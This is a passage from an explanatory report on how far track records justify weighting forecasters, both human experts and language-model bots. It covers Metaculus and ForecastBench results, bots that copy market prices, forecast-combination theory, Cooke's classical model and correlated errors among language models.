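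The reason is easiest to see if every event has a true probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster always says 0.5 and scores exactly 25. A rival who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random scores 26 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, and has roughly one chance in seven of beating the perfect forecaster. The perfect forecaster will usually beat any one such rival, but will finish behind about 14 of them in a field with 100. The best forecasters all give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score, so they are in effect a single contestant. The weaker ones give more varied answers, and some of them score better because their errors happen to match the outcomes.

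The paradox weakens if no contestant is close to perfect. When Aldous spread the errors from 0.15 to 0.45, more accurate contestants won more often, although the best still won less often than intuition suggests. His model also assumes that contestants err independently. He points out that real forecasters read the same news and tend to miss in the same direction, so the simulation's numbers don't transfer directly to any real tournament. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) notes that the spread of scores can give a rough estimate of the best scorers' true errors, but only under assumptions that are hard to verify.

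There is evidence that some people's records reflect skill. Aldous quotes Barbara Mellers and colleagues on a series of geopolitical tournaments whose organisers put each year's top performers into elite teams of *superforecasters*. The superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, two years in a row, despite the expected regression to the mean. Working in a strong team may explain some of this, so we can't tell exactly how much of the original record was skill.

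### Ten bots chosen from 173

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions about events due within a few months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their past accuracy on its site, answered 99 of the same questions.

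Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes how Metaculus formed a team of bots to compare with the professionals. Metaculus ranked the bots by their total score on the questions that the professionals did not answer, took the top ten, and combined their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It then scored this team on the professionals' questions. Because the two sets of questions were separate, lucky forecasts that helped a bot make the team could not also raise the team's score in the comparison.

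The *head-to-head score* for a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for what happened to the professionals' probability for it. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
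| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. At −1.25, the difference is about 1%. The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant, and the spring interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, is consistent with a modest lead for either side. In spring the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, while the bots had an hour and a half.

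For anyone weighting advisors, the more useful result is that adding weaker bots to the team made it less accurate. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, but accuracy fell as more were added, levelling off at around 50 bots. If past rank had been pure luck, the top ten would have been a random sample of the field, and adding the rest should not have hurt accuracy.

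Low skill may not explain the whole decline. More than sixty of the spring bots belonged to Metaculus and used the same prompt with different language models. That prompt therefore strongly influenced the median over the whole field, much as the nine copies of one model dominated the pool in the earlier example.

Individual bots' ranks carried over as well. Of the ten bots in the spring team, six were again among the ten highest-scoring bots on the professionals' questions. Ten bots picked at random would have included fewer than one on average. There are also signs of persistence between contests. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, shows the standings of the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, as of 20 August. Three of the spring tournament's strongest bots held places in the top five. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters its own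 bots.)

Part of this persistence comes from bots consistently answering many questions. Metaculus ranks bots by total score instead of average score, partly to prevent a bot from winning with a few lucky answers. Two bots that answered only 51 and 137 questions in spring had averages that would have put them in the top five, but they finished 41st and 21st. The rule makes sense, but it also means that a high rank partly reflects how many questions a bot answered. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Metaculus Cup, which put it in the top 3%. Among only the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it still ranked 33rd, which put it in the lower half.

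### How many questions it takes to separate two good bots

The spring record separated strong bots from weak ones but was too imprecise to rank the strong ones. Metaculus reports each bot's *peer score*, which compares its log score on each question with everyone else's, so zero is average. The top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, with 95% confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide.

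Those figures imply a standard error of about 2.2 points, about the same as the standard deviation of the ten averages, so luck alone could have spread ten equally good bots this far apart. This doesn't prove the bots are equally good, because picking the top of a longer list narrows the spread of scores. If we test only the highest average against the lowest and treat their errors as independent, the gap just passes the usual threshold for significance. But ten bots make 45 pairs, and the widest of 45 gaps will often pass that threshold by chance.

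The same figures show how long a record would have to be to separate two bots whose true averages differ by 2 points:

1. After 297 questions, each bot's average has a margin of error of about 4.25 points, half the width of its interval.
2. If the two bots' errors are independent, the margin for the difference between them is √2 times as large, or 6.0 points.
3. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of questions. Cutting this one from 6 points to 2 takes nine times as many questions, or roughly 2,700.

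Even with 2,700 questions, a true lead of 2 points would come out as statistically significant only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 5,500 questions. The calculation also assumes that the questions are unrelated, that both bots answer all of them, and that neither bot changes. The last assumption is the least realistic, because 2,700 questions would take three years at about 300 questions per tournament and three tournaments a year. Metaculus lets developers update their bots during a tournament, and developers of language models replace them within months, so the two bots would no longer be in use by the time the record could distinguish them.

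Paired comparison lowers the number. If two bots answer the same questions and tend to do well or badly on the same ones, subtracting one score from the other cancels the luck they share. With a correlation of ρ between their scores, the number of questions needed is

2,700 × (1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.5 cuts it to about 1,350, and one of 0.8 to about 540. Peer scores already remove the difficulty that the whole field shares, so the scores of two unrelated bots may have little correlation left. The leading bots' scores are probably more correlated, since the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey all used recent versions of GPT-5. But choosing between two bots matters less when they make nearly the same errors, because the combined forecast will contain those errors either way.

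These numbers are a problem for weighting methods that are very sensitive to track records. A lead of two points per question is 0.02 in log score, or about 5.9 over 297 questions. The Bayesian update described earlier would give the leading bot roughly e^5.9, or more than 350 times, the weight of the other. That difference would be justified if one of the bots had exactly the true probabilities, but none does, and luck could easily produce a lead of this size. A record as long as FutureEval's can justify dropping the weak bots but not giving the best ones very different weights.

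### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects far more forecasts. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, generated automatically from sources such as stock prices and Wikipedia, and half are *market questions*, taken from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that leaked answers can inflate records on past events. ForecastBench avoids this problem by covering only future events.

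In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked highest. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would arise about 41% of the time. The figure was around 15% for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

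The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems answered different questions, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty that becomes less reliable over time. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlapped heavily, so the results were more consistent with equality than with an AI lead. The human sample is also small. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) counts 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. By August 2026, only 57 of their market questions had been resolved, while some AI systems had answers to more than 3,000.

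Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to the claim of parity a week later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its points are sound. The superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment also complained that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really dataset questions that a lookup in a sports database can settle, and that few market questions resemble what decision-makers need to know. It cited Metaculus as a better comparison, since professionals there had always beaten the bots "by a large margin". That was true when Good Judgment wrote it in July, but in September Metaculus published the near-tie from spring.

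These objections concern the comparison between AI systems and people. They have less bearing on whether the benchmark ranks AI systems correctly against one another, which matters more to someone deciding how much weight to give each system.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July post in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* to support the view that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Alexander argues that the open problem is how far this success extends to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

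ForecastBench also adds a new model to its main leaderboard only after 50 days, because reliable estimates of performance take about that long, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Dominus reports that, in the institute's analysis of market questions, rankings had levelled off by that point at a correlation of around 0.8 to 0.9. About 70% of the models in the top quarter stayed there, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

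A 50-day record also covers only questions that were answered within 50 days. A model could rank well on those but be poor at forecasting events a year away, and the leaderboard would take at least a year to show it.

An advisor's published score can also change without any new forecasts. ForecastBench converts squared errors into a *Brier Index*, on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores about 50. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters' index on market questions as 80.3. By August it was 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their accuracy relative to the market had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the scale, which depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions, and newer questions had been harder. The change affects every entry in the same way, so it can't alter the ranking on any given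 day. But it would mislead anyone who stored the scores as track records and compared one advisor's from April with another's from August.

### Records earned by copying

ForecastBench includes a market price in the prompt for each market question. The price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, but it is still a good forecast, so a model can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment pointed out that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

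Dominus compared the market price with all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Some entries will beat any benchmark by luck if enough of them try, so Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Without it, two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, did significantly better. Luck alone would produce about two such winners among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market.

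Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is appropriate for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. This is a fair argument for the superforecasters, who earned their reputation in earlier tournaments, but it is weaker for Cassi. The institute named Cassi's system because it had a high score on ForecastBench, so the test partly reuses the results that drew attention to it.

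Saying that 442 entries did worse than the price they were shown is also slightly too harsh. The test used the benchmark's scores, which compare each forecast with the market price on the day forecasts were due. The prompts contained only an older price, which is less accurate (an average squared error of 0.084, against 0.077), so an entry that copied it exactly would look a little worse than the market. Dominus allowed for this in a separate count and found that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, or 75%, scored no better than someone who submitted the price in the prompt.

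| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who submits the price in the prompt unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from an experiment in which the institute runs its own models twice on identical questions, once with the market price and once without. Without the price, the models do little better than a forecaster who always says 50%. Seeing it raises their score by more than 16 points and makes them appear competent, but they would score higher still if they just copied it. Someone who saw only the 68.1 and weighted the model accordingly would be crediting it with the market's skill. On a question that nobody trades, the first row would be a better guide to the model's accuracy.

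A forecast close to the market price was not necessarily copied from it. Two good forecasters will often agree, and half of the market questions have prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, where there is little to disagree about. The superforecasters saw the price too, and some mentioned it in their reasoning. Good Judgment describes clearer evidence from a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI forecasting system with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI did as well as the market, and in explaining one forecast it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

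Using a good source is sensible when someone wants only one accurate forecast, but it causes trouble when they combine several advisors. Suppose a market price is always off from the true probability by 0.10, in a random direction. One advisor copies the price. Another works independently and is off by 0.12, also in a random direction. As in Aldous's formula, each advisor's expected loss exceeds the unavoidable minimum by the square of its error.

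| | Copier | Independent advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss (lower is better) | 0.0100 | 0.0144 |
| Improvement over the price | 0 | −0.0044 |
| Excess loss of the advisor's average with the price | 0.0100 | 0.0061 |
| Improvement from averaging with the price | 0 | 0.0039 |

The copier has the better record, so any method that weights advisors by accuracy will give it more weight. But averaging the copier's forecasts with the price changes nothing, while averaging the independent advisor's forecasts with the price removes 39% of the excess loss, because the errors in that advisor's forecasts and in the price sometimes cancel.

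Dominus's remedy is to score advisors on how much they improve on their source. ForecastBench already subtracts the market's error on each question, so it would only have to show the score that a pure copier of the market price would get. Readers could then see which advisors had improved on that price. A weighting scheme could also give influence only for scores above the copier's. The WALLA II mechanism from the previous section similarly compares each model with the combined prediction of the others.

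*Beyond Brier* explains this remedy's limit with simple algebra. If everyone answers the same questions, subtracting the market's score takes the same amount from every forecaster's score, so the ranking stays the same. In the table, the copier still ranks above the independent advisor, with a score of 0 against −0.0044. Subtraction shows that the copier adds nothing, but it doesn't show that the independent advisor adds something.

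To find that out, one has to average each advisor's forecast with the source's and measure how much better the average does than the source alone. By this measure, shown in the last row, the independent advisor does better. With real advisors, the best mixture would rarely be half and half, so someone would have to fit the proportions on one set of questions and test them on another. Both measures also require saving the source's price at the moment the advisor answers, along with the advisor's forecast.

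## Human expert panels: performance weights against equal weights

Researchers have compared performance weights with plain averages on panels of people for more than fifty years, with mixed results. Economists have often found that a plain average of forecasts is at least as accurate as a carefully weighted one. Risk analysts who score experts on how well they judge their own uncertainty have mostly found that weighting helps.

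### The best weights for two forecasters

In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to combine two unbiased forecasts so that the expected squared error is as small as possible. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two forecasters' errors, and ρ the correlation between those errors. The best weight on the first forecaster is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂),

and the second forecaster gets 1 − w. The table applies this to forecasters with errors of 1 and 1.2.

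| Correlation of errors | Weight on the better forecaster | Weight on the other | Expected squared error | Same, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | −0.29 | 0.98 | 1.15 |

*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) notes that the less accurate forecaster's weight turns negative once the correlation between the two forecasters' errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which is 0.83 here. At a correlation of 0.9, the two forecasters share most of their errors, and the worse one tends to exaggerate them. If the better forecaster says 10 and the other says 12, both are probably too high, so the best combination is about 9.4. The two accuracy records taken separately are not enough to work this out, because they don't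 show how the errors are correlated.

The weights also depend heavily on an estimated correlation. With 30 past forecasts, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.80 and 0.95 when the true correlation is 0.9. Even if the sizes of the errors are known exactly, the weight on the better forecaster could then be anything from 0.92 to 1.88. In this example such mistakes add little error because the two forecasts are nearly the same, and either extreme still beats the plain average. A change in the forecasters adds more error. If their correlation later falls to 0.5, the old weight of 1.29 gives an expected squared error of 1.33, against 0.91 for the plain average.

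### The forecast combination puzzle

Plain averages of forecasts often beat weighted averages designed to be optimal, which economists call the *forecast combination puzzle*. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to sampling error in the weights.

In the first row of the table, the best weights reduce the expected squared error by only 0.02, from 0.61 to 0.59. A sampling error of 0.09 in the estimated weight cancels that gain, and it takes about 30 past forecasts to bring the typical sampling error down to that level. With a shorter record, the plain average is the better choice, even though one forecaster is more accurate than the other.

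The problem grows with the number of forecasters. If errors are normally distributed and an analyst estimates all the weights for *N* forecasters from *T* past questions, the expected squared error is larger than the ideal by a factor of

(T − 1) / (T − N).

For ten forecasters, that is 45% more than the ideal with 30 questions and 10% more with 100. If all ten are equally good and equally correlated, the plain average is already ideal, so estimating weights can only make the forecast worse.

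Claeskens and colleagues add that analysts usually estimate the weights from the same data that shaped the forecasts. The combination can then be biased even if every forecast in it is unbiased, and it is not guaranteed to beat the plain average or even the individual forecasters.

Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlations and weighting each forecaster by the inverse of their squared error. In the example, this gives the better forecaster a weight of 0.59 whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the expected squared error is then 1.11, well above the best possible 0.98 but below the plain average's 1.15. They also point out that when the plain average does better, its advantage can be too small to matter in practice, as it was in one well-known set of economic forecasts.

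In *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, Su, Guo and Zhang compared several of these methods on forecasts from the M5 competition, in which teams predicted Walmart's sales. For 154 sales series, they fitted weights on 21 days of forecasts and tested them on the next seven days.

| Method | Error compared with a plain average of the top 20 teams |
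|---|---|
| One over squared error | 1.0% lower |
| One over squared error, adjusted for a single correlation shared by all pairs | 2.6% lower |
| The best team so far on each series | 10% higher |
| Regression with a free weight for each team | 554% higher |

The regression had to estimate 20 weights from 21 days, so the formula above would lead us to expect its failure. The methods that helped estimated far fewer numbers from the record. For example, the second method in the table used one correlation in place of the 190 between pairs of the 20 teams.

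### Cooke's classical model

Most of the evidence for performance weights comes from the *classical model*, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts use it when data are scarce, for example to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. The model scores experts on whether their stated uncertainty is realistic. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the procedure.

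1. The analysts choose *seed questions* from the experts' field, often about ten. The analysts know the answers, or will soon, but the experts don't.
2. For each seed question and each question of real interest, every expert gives three values. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the answer is below the lowest value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.
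3. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analysts calculate the relative entropy between the actual shares and these percentages, and multiply it by twice the number of seed questions. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance.
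4. The *information score* measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over the whole plausible range.
5. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The analysts choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the highest product of the same two scores on the seed questions.
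6. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, and the more overconfident ones give narrower ranges.

| Expert | True answers in each of the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Weight with no cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 84% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 15% |
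| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.4% |

C is twice as informative as A, but C's calibration score is hundreds of times lower, so C has almost no influence. This stops experts from gaining weight through false precision. A cutoff of 0.05 would remove C.

The calibration score also depends a lot on luck. With enough questions, a perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1. If two such experts are equally informative and their scores are independent, one will get at least twice the other's weight about half the time, and at least ten times the weight about one time in ten.

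Related seed questions make this worse. If several of them ask about the same indicator in different regions, one surprise can make a good expert look bad on all of them. Calleo estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with strongly related questions, the usual test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%.

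### The dispute over Cooke's record

The classical model scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison measured success with the model's own formula and tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. Robert Clemen had raised the second problem in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two larger analyses by other researchers, using the same technique, differed on whether performance weights had a significant advantage.

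Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, so their records are equal and their average is exactly right. Removing one of the tails makes the first expert's record four times as good as the second's. The weighted forecast then gives tails a probability of only 0.32, although it is being tested on the tail that was removed. Removing one of the heads has the opposite effect, so the weights always favor the expert who gave the removed result the lower probability.

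Their objection is correct, but the unstable weights in this example still do some harm. The removal test shows a loss of 0.45 in log score per toss compared with the plain average. That exaggerates the harm, because on a fresh toss the same lopsided weights would lose about 0.07 on average.

Colson and Cooke instead trained the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, compared with 32 of 33 when trained and tested on the same questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of the studies.

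Performance weights won because they produced narrower distributions. These are much more informative, and the measure of success multiplies the informativeness score by the calibration score. On new questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

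The evidence on single best estimates is also favourable, but weaker than it looks. Cooke and colleagues report that performance weighting improved on a plain average of the experts' middle values by 65%, meaning that the plain average's typical error was 1.65 times as large. Most of that gain came from combining the experts' whole distributions, which gave a 46% improvement even with equal weights. Performance weighting reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, and this was measured on the same questions used to set the weights. More convincingly, Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues of 75 million predictions on questions that weren't used to set the weights. The performance-weighted middle value was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of these predictions.

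In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2014), Bolger and Rowe questioned whether such short tests justify treating experts differently. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), they argued that ten seed questions are too few to establish calibration and that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements. A 2015 reply with the same title as their paper objected that they had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered that only experiments could settle the matter.

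Cooke and colleagues later tested whether the differences between experts were real. For each of the 49 studies, they shuffled the answers to each seed question among the panel's members 1,000 times, which removes any consistent differences in skill. If the original differences were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled panels' averages in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that noise alone could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

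This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others, but it doesn't mean that ten questions can identify the best one. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight ranged from none of the weight to all of it. They conclude that cross-validation supports "the performance weighting method, but not a specific PW combination" (PW means performance-weighted). The method can improve forecasts on average even when the top expert changes with the choice of questions.

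Researchers have also tried Cooke-style weights on language models, and *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) calls them the most balanced method, though not the best on every measure.

### Select crowds and the Good Judgment Project

A simpler way to use a record is to drop the weaker forecasters and average the rest equally, a method known as a *select crowd*. Suppose ten people make independent errors, five with a standard deviation of 1 and five with a standard deviation of 2. The expected squared error is 0.25 for the average of all ten, 0.20 for the average of the better five, and 1.00 for one of the better forecasters alone. Ideal weights would reduce it to 0.16. Averaging the better five therefore gives more than half of the improvement that ideal weights would give over averaging all ten, and the analyst only has to decide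 who is in the better half.

In 2014 Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick tested select crowds on 90 data sets and found them somewhat more accurate than whole crowds. But on Metaculus, groups of the 5 to 30 users with the best past reputations usually did worse than the median of all users on questions with many participants, possibly because the median gives more weight to recent forecasts and a large crowd keeps its forecast more up to date. Metaculus also had a formula that gave everyone some weight, favoured those with better records, and pushed the result towards 0 or 1. It usually beat both the select groups and the median.

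The best-known use of selection is the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's winning entry in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The project chose its superforecasters from a pool of more than 3,000 people. Colson and Cooke take its victory as strong support for combining forecasts by performance, although teamwork may explain part of the win. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2017 that weighting participants by past accuracy and by how often they updated their current forecast made the combined forecast more accurate. How often people update partly reflects their effort on the present question, which past scores can't measure.

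### Rewarding what a person adds

Weighting people by accuracy can exclude someone whose errors cancel the rest of the crowd's. In 2015 David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed *contribution weights* to avoid this. Their method compares the crowd's past accuracy with and without each person. It drops anyone who made the crowd less accurate, then weights the others equally or in proportion to their contributions.

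For example, suppose A and B both overestimate a quantity by 2 and C underestimates it by 3. The plain average is off by 0.33. C has the largest error, but without C the average would be off by 2. Weighting the three by one over their squared errors would cut C's weight from 33% to 18% and raise the combined error to 1.09. Contribution weights would favour C, which would be justified if this pattern continued.

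Su and colleagues tested the equally weighted version. In the M5 data, it had 0.4% to 2.5% less error than the plain average for groups of ten or more teams, but 3% more for a group of five. It also had more error than the plain average on all three economic indicators from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of US economists. For forecasts of the current quarter's change in unemployment, its error was more than three times as large. A person's contribution depends on who else is in the crowd, so it may be a poor guide when members come and go, as they do in this survey.

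### Using today's forecasts as well as the record

Su and colleagues' own method, *regularized ensemble forecasting*, also looks at the forecasts people are making now. In its simplest form, it chooses the weights wᵢ that minimise

Σ wᵢ² × (forecastᵢ − consensus)² + λ × Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²,

where sᵢ is the weight that forecaster *i*'s past record suggests. The first sum penalises giving weight to forecasts far from the current consensus, and the second penalises departing from the record. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the analyst chooses the value that worked best in recent periods.

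Suppose A's forecast is 1 unit from the consensus and B's is 3 units away. A's weight would be 0.3 and B's 0.7 based on their records alone, but A's would be 0.9 based on today's forecasts alone. With λ at 5, A gets 0.6, halfway between 0.3 and 0.9.

This method had 2.3% to 6.2% less error than the plain average in the M5 data, and 2.5% to 5.7% less in the economic survey. The survey result is more impressive, because weights based only on past records were usually less accurate than the plain average there. The M5 comparison covers a single week of sales, and the researchers picked the teams from the competition's final ranking, which already reflected that week. This gave every method a better pool of forecasters than anyone could have chosen in advance.

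The method also tends to penalize forecasters who know something the others don't. Their forecasts are often far from the consensus, so they lose weight when their forecasts are most valuable. A good past record reduces this penalty but doesn't remove it.

### How much to trust an estimated weight

*Shrinkage* means moving estimated weights part of the way back to equal weights. In the example of two forecasters with uncorrelated errors of 1 and 1.2, the best weights lie about a quarter of the way from equal to estimated weights after 10 past forecasts, about half of the way after 30, and about nine-tenths after 300. After 30 forecasts, the halfway weights have half as much avoidable error as either equal or fully estimated weights. A short record can therefore be useful if it changes the weights only a little.

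These fractions also depend on how much the forecasters differ in skill, because a larger real difference is worth acting on sooner. In Cooke's studies, how much performance weighting helped depended mainly on the quality of the best expert. Performance weights achieved about 2.1 times the combined score of equal weights on held-out questions when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times when it was below 0.5.

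Shrinkage can also happen by accident, as Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026) show with 38 simulated models in *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*. It can happen when an analyst starts from the seemingly neutral assumption that every possible set of weights is equally likely. With 38 models, nearly all of those sets give combined predictions close to the plain average, so it takes a lot of data to move away from it.

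Shrinkage cannot make up for a record on the wrong questions. A longer record brings the estimated weights closer to those that would have been best in the past, which may not suit the new questions. Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters predict the same indicators every quarter, yet their past accuracy was a poor basis for weights, possibly because the panel kept changing. In Cooke's method, the same experts answer both the seed questions and the questions of interest, but the seed questions are only proxies, and analysts rarely learn the answers to the questions of interest. The 42 wins in 49 studies show that weights based on some seed questions carry over to other seed questions from the same field. Whether they carry over to questions about the future of an ice sheet depends on how well the analysts chose the seed questions.

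## Experiments with panels of language models: accuracy weights and shared errors

In the formula for two human forecasters, the best weights depend on how closely the forecasters' errors are correlated. Developers train different language models on much of the same text, so the models on a panel are likely to share many errors, and researchers have begun to measure how many.

### How many independent advisors a panel is worth

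Suppose *n* advisors all have the same error variance, σ², and any two of them have errors with correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of *m* independent advisors would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisors that the panel is worth:

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).**

Fifteen models with an error correlation of 0.6 are worth 15/(1 + 14 × 0.6) = 15/9.4, or about 1.6 independent models. A hundred would be worth 1.66, and adding more could never bring the total above 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Weighting cannot raise this limit, because when every pair of models has a correlation of 0.6, any set of weights that adds up to 1 leaves at least 60% of a single model's error variance.

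Several researchers have applied the formula to real panels. Kohli used it for the nine AI judges mentioned at the start. *SynthAVE* (2026) used it for 21 judge configurations that checked labels on e-commerce products, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used it for five models that classified software. Zhang's *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) applied it to daily stock calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

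| Panel | Advisors | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Software classifiers | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Zhang | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The last two rows need careful interpretation. The software study estimated its correlation from how often the models gave the same answer, including when they were all correct. In Zhang's data, when all three models made a call on the same stock, their calls were nearly always "buy", so they were bound to be right or wrong together. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for three independent voters of the same accuracy.

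A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than every individual judge in it. But no set of positive weights can correct an error that every judge makes in the same way. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

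Models can be wrong on the same questions just because those questions are hard. How much this harms a vote depends on whether they also choose the same wrong answer. Suppose four of ten models are right. The correct answer still gets the most votes if the other six split evenly among three wrong options, but it loses if all six choose the same one.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm, which covered 71 models and had three wrong options per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

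On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. Accuracy made a bigger difference. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models did. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, and sharing a company or a base architecture each added about 7.

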